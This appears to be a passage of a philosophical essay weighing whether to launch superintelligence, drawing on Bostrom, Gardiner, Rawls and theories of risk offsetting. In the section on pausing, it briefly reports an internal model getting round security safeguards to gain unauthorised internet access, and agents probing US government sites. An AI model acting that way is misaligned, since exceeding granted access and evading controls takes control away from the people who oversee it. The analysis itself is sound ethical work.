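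The model's main calculations assume that AI stops being dangerous when the sprint ends, perhaps because an AI that is still under control can help make its successors safe. In that case, *p* can represent the total risk from all the risky steps, and the break-even formula still works. If AI remains dangerous after the sprint, *k* must include that continuing risk. If AI itself added a risk of 0.1% a year to the 0.01% left over from other dangers, the world would be more dangerous than it was before the launch, and AI would not break even over any horizon.

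## Could the same protection be had with less risk from AI?

The fourth step of the argument for building advanced AI is that no safer route gives as much protection. Comparing building AI with never building it doesn't test this step, because building AI could be better than doing nothing but worse than another option.

Ord's estimates imply a background risk of roughly 9% a century. Suppose, with invented figures, that launching superintelligence now carries a 5% risk and then cuts the background risk to 1% a century, while a set of safer tools carries a 0.5% risk and cuts the background risk only to 5%.

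| What people do | Total risk over 100 years | Total risk over 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% | 17% |
| Launch now | 6.0% | 6.9% |
| Use only the safer tools | 5.5% | 10.2% |
| Use the tools for 20 years, then launch at a 1% risk | 3.3% | 4.2% |

Over one century, the safer tools leave less total risk than an immediate launch, even though they remove only half as much background risk. An immediate launch does better than the tools alone over two centuries, because its greater protection has more time to make up for the launch risk. Using the tools first and launching later is the best option over either period, but this depends on safety work cutting the launch risk from 5% to 1% in the meantime. If the launch risk were still 5% after 20 years, total risk with the delayed launch would be about 8% over two centuries, and launching immediately would have been better.

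Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk from AI depends on how developers build it and how societies govern it, and so isn't a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, a supporter of AI has to show that its risk is worth taking and also that nobody could get the same protection with less risk.

### Building the defences first

Bostrom's rule of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones is called *differential technological development*, a term he introduced in 2002. The order of inventions can matter even if all of them arrive eventually. If scientists learn to make vaccines quickly before anyone learns to design plagues, people never face designed plagues without that protection. The rule can work even if, as Bostrom suspects, people can seldom give up a technology forever.

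Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a similar proposal in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. Under the name d/acc, or *defensive acceleration*, he called for faster progress on technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as clean indoor air, secure software and infrastructure that keeps working in a disaster. He also argued that defences should not depend on a central authority, because a government strong enough to stop every danger could itself become dangerous. Air filters protect people without the extensive surveillance that a worldwide search for secret laboratories would need.

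*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by the research nonprofit Forethought, applies the idea to AI itself. It argues for speeding up AI tools that forecast new dangers, help rivals negotiate, verify treaties, detect outbreaks or automate research on AI safety. Companies will build many of these tools anyway, so Forethought doubts that anyone could bring an important one forward by decades. But a few months could be enough. If a model that can design new viruses arrives in March and software that can recognise its designs arrives in September, finishing the software six months sooner would spare the world six months of exposure.

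People could do this by collecting training data, writing tests for developers to aim at, or persuading companies to devote computing power to protective work. A small group can often start without anyone else's agreement, whereas delaying a dangerous capability may require agreement from everyone who could build it. Forethought thinks around 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on such tools. Its *AI tools for strategic awareness* has since introduced design sketches for some of them.

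Protective tools can have harmful uses too. Forethought warns that better coordination could help a small clique seize power and keep it. A tool that makes promises binding could also help extortionists by making their threats more believable. Automated safety research may be the hardest case, because an AI that can do it well can probably also do the research that makes AI more powerful. An air filter has no comparable harmful use, so some protective technologies are much safer to speed up than others.

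Even very good defences might leave a lot of risk. More than half of Ord's 9% comes from unforeseen dangers and his mixed group, so ending every danger that he estimates individually would still leave a risk of just over 5%. The safer tools in the table would have to be extremely good to reduce the risk even that far. To reduce it further, they would have to help people notice a new danger and respond in time. Forecasting tools and broad defences such as food stores might help with that, but there is little evidence about how much.

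### AI that does one job

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the shapes of proteins, which helps scientists design drugs. It can't browse the internet or make plans, so people have little reason to fear it will escape control. If systems like it could design vaccines, search for asteroids and find software flaws, people might get much of AI's protection without building a general agent, a system that pursues goals across many kinds of task.

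In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed something more ambitious, a "Scientist AI" with broad knowledge but no goals of its own. It would explain what it observed and answer questions with probabilities, leaving people to decide what to do. A government could ask it how likely a vaccine was to work. It could also ask how likely another AI's plan was to cause serious harm, and block the plan if the probability was too high.

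For an AI that only answers questions to replace superintelligence, good answers would have to be enough, and sometimes they wouldn't be. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that defenders will need powerful, aligned AI to stop rogue agents in real time. A person who has to read each answer before acting would be too slow. Still, a spam filter acts instantly without being a general agent, and specialised software might handle many attacks the same way.

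Users may not want to keep a system specialised either. Someone who gets excellent advice from an AI will be tempted to connect it to software that carries out the advice, which would make it an agent. Specialised AI also does little to prevent misuse, since a tool that designs proteins for medicine may also be able to design toxins. Its main advantage is a lower risk that people lose control of it.

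Superintelligence could do more than specialised AI if it ran laboratories, built factories and responded to attacks without waiting for people. But this would require the autonomy that makes it hard to control. Where protection depends mainly on money or political agreement, as with asteroids and climate change, the need for superintelligence is much less clear.

Many people who want AI development to slow down would still welcome less dangerous kinds of AI. The AI safety researcher Daniel Eth, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thinks almost everyone who signed a letter calling for a slower pace wants better chatbots, doctors and science, but not superintelligence in 2027.

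### Stopping just before the launch

Bostrom's 2026 paper first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it, but most of the paper is about when to launch. One of his models divides the wait into phases. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems, so safety improves at a moderate rate. Once they have AGI but haven't deployed it widely, they can test the real system and use it in safety work. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for a few weeks or months, then fast progress for perhaps another year, moderate progress for several years, and very slow progress after that.

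In an invented example, the risk is 20% when AGI first exists. It halves within three months and halves again over the next year. It then falls by a tenth each year for five years, and by a fiftieth each year after that. The risk drops from 20% to 5% in the first 15 months, but only to about 3% over the next five years.

How long people should wait before launching advanced AI depends on whose deaths count. For people alive now, who on Bostrom's figures have about a 2.5% chance of dying each year, it is best to launch after about 15 months. Waiting another year would remove only half a percentage point of AI risk, which is less than their risk of dying in that year. But if the aim is humanity's survival, ordinary deaths don't count, and it is worth waiting the full six years because the only risk from waiting is the background hazard of about 0.1% a year.

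In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause lasts months or a few years. He also tries a case where the yearly death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 before the launch, which happens to be close to that background hazard. This lengthens the best pause, but not dramatically, partly because he counts each future year of life for 3% less than the year before. When he halves that discount, the best pauses lengthen, especially if AI is still very dangerous. His advice to pause only briefly therefore carries less weight for someone concerned with future people.

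Bostrom finds that, because safety improves fastest once AGI exists, it can be worth hurrying to build AGI and then pausing before launching it. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In another version of the model, developers test the system repeatedly and launch sooner if it keeps passing. The tests are weak, because a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe still passes four times out of five. They are better at catching terrible systems than at telling a 10% risk from a 20% one.

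All this assumes that most of the danger comes when people deploy the system. However, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an internal OpenAI model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. If a future model could cause a catastrophe from inside a laboratory, the months of fastest safety progress would be dangerous too, and hurrying towards them would be a mistake.

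Bostrom also lists 14 ways that a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. A pause might come too early, so that people think it was pointless and refuse to stop when it matters. An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military programmes. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might advance suddenly when it ended, leaving people less time to learn from weaker systems. A temporary pause might also become permanent. Bostrom considers these outcomes plausible but gives no probabilities for them.

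He is more comfortable with a leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions. That needs no new authority, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks any lead today is only a few months, which would barely cover the most productive part of the pause.

### If a careful developer waits

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) says that not building AI might leave it to authoritarian powers, but also calls building it too fast reckless. The same worry applies between companies. Suppose a careful developer could launch now with a 5% risk, or wait a year and cut the risk to 3%, while a careless rival would launch with a 15% risk. Waiting lowers the total risk only if the rival has less than a one in six chance of launching first. But if the rival's risk is also 5%, waiting can't raise the total, however likely the rival is to launch first. Competition is therefore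 a reason to launch early only if the rival is both close behind and considerably more dangerous.

Events in 2026 provide a small test. In the summer, after a breach at the AI start-up Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and introduced monitoring that added about 20% to the computing cost of its riskiest work. Anthropic said then that it did not need to slow down (The Next Web, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*). On 12 September the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Later that month OpenAI stopped training its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more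 persistent but "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

By 30 November, Anthropic had delayed training its next model until at least January. Lotz reports that it also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve later ones. So when OpenAI slowed down, its closest rival eventually did too, and OpenAI resumed training with tighter controls. This is weak evidence against the idea that a developer who holds back always loses the lead to someone worse, because the pauses were short. A developer six months ahead would lose only about 8% of its lead in two weeks. Both companies acknowledge that slowing down makes them less competitive, and a year-long pause would test their resolve much more.

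Longer restraint also faces legal and political obstacles. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust suit that accuses the four companies of coordinating their slowdown. Condon reports that President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China and intended to stay ahead, but that he agreed with Xi Jinping the same week to share information about AI dangers. OpenAI says it will support international standards for deciding when development should slow or stop.

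Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects that a slowdown would help China. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he has demonstrated it. He asks how a small advantage in one model would turn into military domination, and why, if AI became that powerful, Americans should expect to control it. His questions matter because a Chinese lead adds existential risk only if Chinese developers would be more careless or use AI more destructively. Bostrom suggests that if the two countries were equally advanced, they might both temporarily suspend large training runs and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

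### The cost of waiting, and of a lasting ban

At a background hazard of 0.1% a year, a two-week pause adds a risk of about 1 in 26,000. People can also keep using existing models to design vaccines or repair software while developers pause the next ones, so a short pause gives up very little protection. If only careful companies pause, attackers may get better models from someone else, which is one reason Pachocki wants powerful AI for defence. He adds that this need must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

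Yudkowsky and Soares want a lasting ban, set by a worldwide treaty with no end date. It would cover advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. According to Bostrom, they still seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, and suggest that genetically engineered geniuses could help humanity do it safely. A public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 called instead for a prohibition that would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be safe and the public strongly supported it.

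If every country obeyed a ban, no careless rival could take the lead, but background risk would keep accumulating, reaching about 5% over 50 years at the same hazard rate. The ban would still lower total risk if it cut AI's risk from 50% to 5%, but would raise it if AI's risk were only 4% without the ban. Unless it made exceptions, the ban could also hold back specialised AI that uses the same chips and algorithms. Bostrom warns that strict global enforcement might lead to totalitarian government. If that became permanent, it could itself be an existential catastrophe, so the total risk should include its probability.

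### How much protection needs the most dangerous AI?

Most of the protection against familiar dangers probably doesn't require superintelligence. People could clean indoor air, watch for outbreaks, track asteroids and secure software with existing or specialised AI, and in many cases the main obstacle is a lack of money or agreement. The case for superintelligence is stronger for dangers that nobody has foreseen, and for keeping the risk low over thousands of years. If Ord is right about how much risk lies outside the familiar dangers, the most dangerous AI systems might provide anywhere from a small part of the possible protection to more than half of it.

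Nobody has good evidence for a narrower range, because nobody has tried a serious programme of safer defences or built an aligned superintelligence to compare it with. Without that evidence, there is a good case for trying the safer defences first. If they prove too weak, people can still build superintelligence later, but they can't undo a launch that went wrong. The case weakens if developers won't wait, though better defences would still make the world somewhat safer at launch.

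## Which generations bear the AI risk, and which get the protection?

In the running example, a launch with a 10% risk takes about 117 years to make humanity more likely to have survived than it would have been without the launch. Hardly anyone alive today will live that long. So a launch can lower the total risk over several centuries while raising it for the people alive at the time.

The background hazard in that example is 0.1% a year, and it falls to 0.01% if the launch succeeds. For someone alive now with 40 years left to live, the chance of an existential catastrophe in that time without AI is 1 − e^(−0.001 × 40), or 3.9%. With AI, this person faces the launch risk and then 40 years at the lower rate, so the chance is 1 − 0.9 × e^(−0.0001 × 40), or 10.4%.

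A person born after a successful launch, with 80 years to live, faces only the lower rate, so their risk over those years is 1 − e^(−0.0001 × 80), or 0.8%. If nobody had built AI, it would have been 1 − e^(−0.001 × 80), or 7.7%.

| Who | Lifetime risk without AI | Lifetime risk with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Adult alive at the launch, 40 years left | 3.9% | 10.4% |
| Baby born just before the launch, 80 years left | 7.7% | 10.7% |
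| Baby born after a successful launch, 80 years left | 7.7% | 0.8% |

Everyone who gains is born after the AI is launched. Today's children lose along with their parents, so parents would not be taking the risk for children they already have.

This transfer depends on the size of the launch risk. AI would make the adult in the table safer if that risk were below about 3.5%, and the baby born just before the launch safer if that risk were below about 7%. At 2%, most living people gain, but those with less than about 22 years left to live lose, because they face the launch risk and die before they get much of the protection.

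### Two ways of counting

Humanity's chance of surviving looks quite different from these lifetime risks.

| Years after launch | Humanity survives without AI | Humanity survives with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 97.0% | 89.7% |
| 117 | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| 500 | 60.7% | 85.6% |

The lifetime figures give the risk to a person who exists. The 0.8% excludes the launch risk because anyone born after a successful launch doesn't face it. The survival figures include the launch risk because they are forecasts made today, before anyone knows how the launch will go.

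Suppose a couple's great-grandchild would be born 100 years from now and live for 80 years. The chance that humanity lasts to the end of that life is about 84% without AI and 88% with it. The improvement is much smaller than the drop from 7.7% to 0.8% suggests, because there is a 10% chance that the launch fails and the great-grandchild is never born.

The survival figures show how likely humanity is to last, while the lifetime figures show whose lives a launch makes more dangerous. The lifetime figures matter particularly to people who think that never being born harms nobody. A supporter of AI who quotes only the 85.6% leaves out who bears the added risk.

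### The usual worry, turned round

People who write about justice between generations mostly worry about the opposite transfer. In *Accepting Collective Responsibility for the Future*, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner describes *front-loaded goods*, such as energy from coal, which benefit the generation that produces them but leave most of the burdens to later generations. A *back-loaded good* burdens its producers now and benefits people later. Gardiner imagines a series of generations that don't overlap and care only about what happens in their own time. Each will produce too many front-loaded goods and too few back-loaded ones, and the burdens may accumulate until some later generation faces a disaster. He calls this the "tyranny of the contemporary". *Protecting future generations*, also by Gardiner, finds the same shifting of burdens onto later generations in climate change and nuclear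 protection.

Gardiner's main case is climate change, so applying his terms to AI extends his idea. In the running example, the safety AI brings is a back-loaded good, because living people take on about six percentage points of extra risk and their successors get the protection. A selfish generation would therefore refuse to launch and leave the launch to the next generation, which would have the same reason to refuse.

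Bostrom describes a similar trap. If the people who control the launch always belong to a group that would do better to wait for decades, they may delay until others with their own reasons for delay replace them. He thinks competition would probably prevent this. Still, waiting can simply leave the risk to later generations, unless people use the time to make the launch safer.

It is odd that the AI companies are in a hurry. If Gardiner is right about how generations behave, the people building AI most likely expect to gain from it in their own lifetimes, through profits, power or medicine. AI then looks much more like a front-loaded good, since people alive now get the wealth, while a failed launch would prevent all later generations from existing.

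Gardiner also warns of moral corruption, the temptation to describe a problem in a way that suits oneself. A company that expects to earn billions from AI would find it convenient to say it was protecting future people. The claim might still be true, and a rough test is whether the company would be willing to delay launch whenever waiting made future people safer, even if it meant missing the profits. In the earlier example, where safety work cut the launch risk by a tenth each year, waiting about 23 years gave humanity the best chance of survival.

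### May one generation take the risk for the next?

It can't always be wrong to burden living people for the safety of those who come later. Governments tax people to build flood defences that will mostly protect their descendants, and few taxpayers think this violates their rights. Gardiner assumes that every generation owes the future at least some projects that burden it now and mainly benefit later generations.

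But only a few people in a generation decide to launch, and nearly everyone else bears the risk. A scientist who tests a new vaccine on herself makes a sacrifice, but if she secretly injects her neighbours, she sacrifices them, even if she also injects herself and the vaccine later saves thousands of people. When a launch makes living people less safe for the sake of future people, those who had no say in it are in the neighbours' position, unless somebody had the authority to accept the risk for them.

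Future generations could perhaps compensate living people for bearing the risk. *Efficiency and future generations* argues that the waste in greenhouse gas emissions can be corrected without making anyone worse off, because the benefit is large enough for every country and generation to share. Living people could leave a cleaner atmosphere and keep more of the other resources for themselves. They could do something similar with AI by consuming more now and leaving less to successors who would be safer and probably richer. However, they would need to receive this compensation before the AI is launched, because anyone it killed could not be compensated afterwards. Extra consumption also makes up for higher fuel bills much better than it makes up for being killed.

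### Just savings

Gosseries (2008), in *Theories of intergenerational justice*, compares philosophers' views on how much each generation should save for the next. In his sense, a generation saves if it hands on more capital than it inherited and dissaves if it hands on less. Capital includes technology, institutions and the environment as well as machines and money. He doesn't discuss the risk of extinction, but it seems natural to treat safety as part of what a generation hands on. Launching advanced AI would then be a kind of saving if it made the living less safe but their successors safer.

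Utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, will often require early generations to consume less, because so many later people will benefit. Gosseries compares capital to a bag of seeds, which people can eat now or sow for a much bigger harvest. But nobody knows how many generations will follow, so every generation may have to keep sacrificing for the next. A utilitarian who accepts a 10% launch risk for the sake of future generations could have to accept another later, if it promised a further gain that lasted long enough.

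Other theories require less. On the view that Gosseries calls indirect reciprocity, each generation must hand on at least as much as it received, because otherwise it would free-ride on its ancestors' efforts. It may pass on more but doesn't have to. If people inherited a world with a hazard of 0.1% a year and leave it at 0.1%, they have done their duty without launching advanced AI. They would owe more if they had made the world more dangerous themselves, for instance by inventing new ways to design plagues.

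John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) started much of this debate, argued that generations must save until they can keep just institutions stable, and after that only have to maintain what they have. A supporter of AI could fairly argue that humanity is still in the saving stage because its institutions aren't secure. At an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, they have a 63% chance of perishing within a thousand years. But launching advanced AI puts the institutions themselves at risk, whereas ordinary saving only makes early generations poorer.

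Rawls also proposed that people choose a rate of saving by picking a principle that they would follow themselves and would want earlier generations to have followed, whichever generation they turn out to belong to. The condition about earlier generations works badly for gambles with extinction. Everyone born after a successful launch will be glad that their ancestors went ahead, and would be just as glad if the risk had been 99%, while the people who would have objected were never born. So only the generation that faces the launch can give a useful answer, and in the running example the launch makes that generation less safe.

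Gosseries thinks Rawls didn't go far enough. He argues that once institutions are secure, a generation with a surplus should give it to its own worst-off members instead of passing it on, because otherwise the worst-off people in history will be worse off than they needed to be. *Are generational savings unjust?* (Gaspart and Gosseries, 2007) defends this principle, with several exceptions. Not every reader of Rawls would accept it, and a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Intergenerational Ethics* questions whether Rawls's second stage leads to a steady-state economy.

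Applied to safety, Gosseries's rule counts against the launch, because the highest risk among the 80-year lives in the table is 7.7% without AI and 10.7% with it. But he also imagines a foreseeable earthquake that will strike the next generation and spare this one. He thinks the present generation must then save so that the next doesn't end up worse off than it is. If the background hazard were going to double for the next generation, an 80-year life without AI would carry a risk of 14.8%, and the same rule would favour launching. So someone who cares most about the worst-off generation needs to know whether the other dangers are growing before judging the launch, and Bostrom thinks they probably are.

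### What living people might gain

The lifetime risks in the table count only existential catastrophes. Most living people will die of something else, and superintelligence might prevent that. In Bostrom's simplest model, a successful launch gives people 1,400 years of life instead of 40, so launching raises life expectancy at any risk below about 97%. At a 10% risk, the expected gain is over 1,200 years. Even if AI did far less for medicine, a launch with that risk would raise average life expectancy if success added more than about four and a half years to the 40. If this is right, a launch doesn't sacrifice living people for the sake of future people, though it may still sacrifice those who get none of the medicine.

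Bostrom doesn't treat 97% as a recommendation, and he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In a note at the top of the online version, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and adds that his planned analysis of existential risk might never get done.

Bostrom's more elaborate models also give reasons to lower the figure. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it at once, which suggests that they value the years they already expect more than extra ones. Adding his value for this reluctance to the simple model lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to about 93%. Counting each year of life 3% less than the year before, as he also does, instead lowers it to about 44%. Nearly all the tolerance for very high risks therefore comes from giving full weight to years that are centuries away.

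Counting life after the launch as twice as good as life now would raise the 44% to about 72%. Bostrom tries that assumption too, but a study he cites for another purpose makes it harder to accept. The study found that more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health. Evidently they didn't think illness had halved the value of their lives, though a successful launch might offer much more than health.

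Häggström thinks Bostrom's disclaimers do not fully excuse him. He argues that a writer who has done so much to make people care about the far future is responsible for choosing to publish the calculation that leaves it out. He also objects that the model measures people's well-being and ignores most of what they want. He expects that the average person would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, and some people who are old or very ill might well accept 1%. But he is surely right that few would accept 95%, and that imposing it on them for their own good would be extreme paternalism.

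Another objection draws on a footnote where Bostrom says the probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. In the model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is therefore no worse than a plan certain to kill 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that plan monstrous. Yet the gamble is worse for future generations, because it would probably leave nobody, whereas the plan's survivors could have descendants. A defender can answer that picking out victims is different from running a risk everybody shares. That may be true, but the difference is one of fairness or rights, and the model measures only life expectancy.

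### The old, the young and the poor

Living people would not all gain equally from an early launch. Suppose that waiting five years would cut the launch risk from 10% to 1%. For a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, whose yearly chance of dying is about 0.07%, waiting would raise the chance of living through a successful launch from 90% to 99%. For someone with a life expectancy of five years, it would lower that chance from 90% to about 36%. Old people have the least reason to want a launch if protection from catastrophe is the only benefit, but the most reason to want it soon if AI can also cure ageing.

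Bostrom says that people who are sick, poor or miserable should also tend to prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose. If a government gives extra weight to the worst off, as many philosophers think it should, that is a reason to launch sooner. He considers the objection that people who have reached about 70 have had a full life and gain little from more years, which would give the young the stronger claim and favor a later launch. He rejects this because extra years at 80 seem less valuable mainly when they bring illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might end.

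His argument about the poor is weaker. He leaves aside which countries would benefit most, and his model gives everybody the new medicine at once. Poor countries might wait a long time for it, as they did for Covid vaccines, but a failed launch would affect them immediately. At a 10% risk, a person with 40 years left who never gets the medicine can expect to live only 36.

### If the AI risk never goes away

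If AI stays dangerous for as long as people use it, each generation bears the AI risk and also gets the protection, so no generation gives up safety to protect another. Suppose there is no launch risk, AI adds a risk of 0.05% a year, and it cuts the other dangers from 0.1% a year to 0.01%. An adult with 40 years left then faces a risk of 2.4% instead of 3.9%, and anybody with 80 years left, now or later, faces 4.7% instead of 7.7%. If AI added 0.1% a year, the figures would be 4.3% and 8.4%, and every generation would be less safe than without AI.

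In that last case, Gardiner's usual worry applies again. The people who built AI could enjoy the first gains in wealth and leave their successors dependent on dangerous systems. The economist Charles Jones has modelled this kind of choice. In his model, as Bostrom summarises it, AI speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and a planner decides how long to run it. The best stopping point depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra wealth falls as people get richer. If AI also lowers death rates, the planner should tolerate far more risk. Later generations would depend on someone still being able to switch the AI off.

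### A smaller version of the same choice

Countries with nuclear power already have to decide how much danger to accept now for the sake of people in the far future. Taebi and Kloosterman (2007), in *To Recycle or Not to Recycle?*, compare two ways of dealing with spent reactor fuel. If a country buries the fuel, it stays dangerous for about 200,000 years. If the country extracts the uranium and plutonium and reuses them as fuel, the remaining waste stays dangerous for about 5,000 years. But recycling exposes people now to more radiation risk from processing and transport. It also produces separated plutonium, and eight kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium is enough for a bomb like the one dropped on Nagasaki.

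Taebi and Kloosterman don't say whether burial or recycling is right. They think those who favour burial should explain why they are willing to leave 200,000 years of risk to others, and those who favour recycling should explain why people today should accept more danger. Recycling makes both the present and the future more dangerous if nobody destroys the plutonium, so its supporters also have to make it plausible that reactors will use it up. When Taebi and Kloosterman wrote, reactors were consuming only about a third of the plutonium that the plants separated, and some 200 tons had piled up.

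The same condition applies to AI. Taking the risk of launching it makes future people safer only if the background hazard falls and stays low. AI would have one advantage over recycling, because its protection would begin at once, whereas the radiation benefits of recycling appear only after about 5,000 years.

In other respects the nuclear case is easier to defend. The people who run the extra risk belong to the generation that used the electricity, so they are dealing with their own waste. The burden can still fall unfairly within a generation, as when the Netherlands sends its spent fuel to a plant in France. In *The Morally Desirable Option for Nuclear Power Production*, Taebi argues that the present generation should try to protect the interests of future ones because it is using up the uranium and leaving the waste. Living people created some of the background risk that AI might remove,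 but they inherited nuclear weapons and did not create the risk from asteroids.

*Consideration on the Intergenerational Ethics on Uranium Waste Disposal* reports that radiation experts' international commission also sets a standard, under which future people should get at least as much protection from today's actions as people get now. This standard doesn't require anyone to make sacrifices so that future people are ten times safer.

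The two cases differ most in the consequences of failure. An accident at a nuclear fuel recycling plant could kill many people, but future generations would still exist, and most of them would be no worse off than if the country had buried its spent fuel. A failed AI launch would prevent the future people it was meant to protect from ever existing. So the nuclear case gives some support to accepting extra danger now for the sake of future generations, but it doesn't support risking their existence.

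## Can reducing one risk cancel the wrong of imposing another?

Suppose that launching advanced AI adds 5 percentage points of existential risk and removes 6. If we net the two, the launch just makes people one point safer. *Offsetting* means pairing an action that raises a risk with another that lowers it by as much. Whether netting is fair depends on when offsetting makes the whole course of action permissible. Barry and Cullity (2021) answer this in *Offsetting and Risk Imposition*. They ask whether people may fly or drive if they also pay to remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as they emit, but they develop their theory using examples of boats on a river.

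### Four baselines

Each motorboat trip on the river releases 100 units of a toxin, enough to cause one expected cancer death in the town downstream. A man goes boating and at the same time runs an extractor that removes 100 units. Barry and Cullity think he does nothing wrong as far as risk is concerned, though his trip might be wrong for some other reason. Whether he makes anyone less safe depends on the *baseline*, the situation we compare his conduct with. The *Standard Baseline* is the danger the townspeople would face if he did nothing. They face the same danger either way, so by this baseline he makes nobody less safe.

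Now suppose the townspeople have already paid him to remove 100 units. He removes them, then goes boating and puts 100 units back. He still passes the Standard Baseline, but he has cheated the town, because he owed it a cleaner river. The *Moralized Baseline* is the danger people would face if he did only what he already owed them. Compared with that baseline, his boat trip adds one expected death.

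In another case, his neighbour Ned is about to go boating without an extractor. The man pays Ned to stay at home and goes boating himself. The river is no more toxic than if Ned had gone, but Barry and Cullity think the man acts wrongly, because he has only replaced Ned's poison with his own. The *Attributional Baseline* is the danger people would face if Ned stayed at home and the man did nothing, so stopping Ned does not count in the man's favour.

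The *Combined Baseline* deals with cases that mix these features. Suppose the river holds 1,000 units, the town has paid the man to extract 100, and Ned is planning a trip. The man extracts the 100 units, pays Ned to stay home and goes boating, which leaves 1,000 units in the river.

| Baseline | Units in the river for comparison | Units he adds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: he does nothing, and Ned boats | 1,100 | None |
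| Moralized: he only extracts, and Ned boats | 1,000 | None |
| Attributional: he does nothing, and Ned stays at home | 1,000 | None |
| Combined: he only extracts, and Ned stays at home | 900 | 100 |

He passes three of the comparisons by using Ned's trip to hide that he put back what the town had paid him to remove. Under Barry and Cullity's theory, his conduct must not impose excessive risk by any of the four comparisons.

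Running the extractor is *sequestering*, which means removing a hazard already present. Paying Ned is *forestalling*, which means stopping someone else from adding one. Planting trees sequesters greenhouse gases, while giving people cleaner cooking stoves forestalls emissions. Barry and Cullity's theory lets people offset by sequestering but generally not by forestalling.

### When the forbidden option is safer

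Berkey, in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?* (2024), accepts the Standard and Moralized Baselines but not the Attributional one. He imagines that the river already holds 1,000 units and that Ned plans to add 100. The man wants to go boating and has $100 to spend on offsetting. He could spend it all on extracting 100 units, or he could pay Ned $50 to stay at home and use the other $50 to extract 50 more.

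If the man only extracts, he and Ned each add 100 units and he removes 100, so the river ends up with 1,100. If he pays Ned and extracts 50, it ends up with 1,050. The second plan costs him the same and is better for the town. But under the Attributional Baseline, he has still added 50 units to a river that would otherwise contain 1,000, which amounts to half an expected death. Barry and Cullity's theory therefore permits the first plan and forbids the second. As Berkey notes, they suggest at one point that forestalling might be justified when it is necessary to reduce people's overall risk, but elsewhere they say that such a reduction isn't enough.

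Berkey agrees that something is wrong with replacing Ned's trip. He thinks the problem is that the man takes advantage of Ned's bad intentions to justify endangering people more cheaply. He proposes that anyone who imposes a risk must spend at least what it would cost to remove that risk by sequestering, and must spend it on whatever mix of methods makes people safest. In his example, the man must pay Ned and extract 50 units. If nobody had invented an extractor, the man wouldn't be allowed to go boating, however many neighbours he paid to stay at home.

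This seems better than the Attributional Baseline because it never implies that anyone should choose the more toxic river at the same cost. It is also demanding. Carbon offsets are cheap partly because so few people buy them, so Berkey thinks people who emit greenhouse gases for pleasure should pay what sequestration would cost if everyone did their share.

### Changing who is harmed

Even sequestering carbon to offset emissions may harm people. Weather is so sensitive to small changes that driving on Sunday and planting a tree on Monday will alter where storms strike decades later. Some people will die who would otherwise have lived, even though others will be saved. In *Should I offset or should I do more good?*, Stefánsson argues that each person has a right not to be harmed, and that helping someone else does not respect that right. If he is right, offsetting is only a way of doing good,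 and a poor one. He estimates that offsetting an American's lifetime emissions, which may cost $6,000, would save at most seven years of life in total, whereas a malaria charity could be expected to save one or two lives with the same money.

Barry and Cullity, in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, reply with the example of a lottery. Somebody will draw one of 100 numbered balls from a bag, and the person with that number will be harmed. If you shake the bag before the draw, there is a 99% chance that you change who is harmed. But everyone still has a 1 in 100 chance of being harmed, so nobody can accuse you of recklessness. The same is true of someone who boats and runs an extractor on the same river, and of someone who rows and stirs up the toxin with the oars. Greg, however, boats on one river and runs his extractor in another. He makes one town more dangerous and another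 safer, and it is hard to see how he could justify this to the first town.

Stefánsson and Mac Willners rejected the comparison in *Why Offsetting Is Not Like Shaking a Bag* (2023). In *Another Shake of the Bag* (2025), Barry and Cullity replied that Stefánsson and Mac Willners had mistaken its point, which is only that changing who gets harmed differs from worsening anyone's prospects. Barry and Cullity are surely right about that. Pressing the button at a pedestrian crossing changes the timing of many journeys, and so probably who has an accident, but nobody calls it reckless. It doesn't follow that an act is permissible whenever it worsens nobody's prospects, and Barry and Cullity don't claim this.

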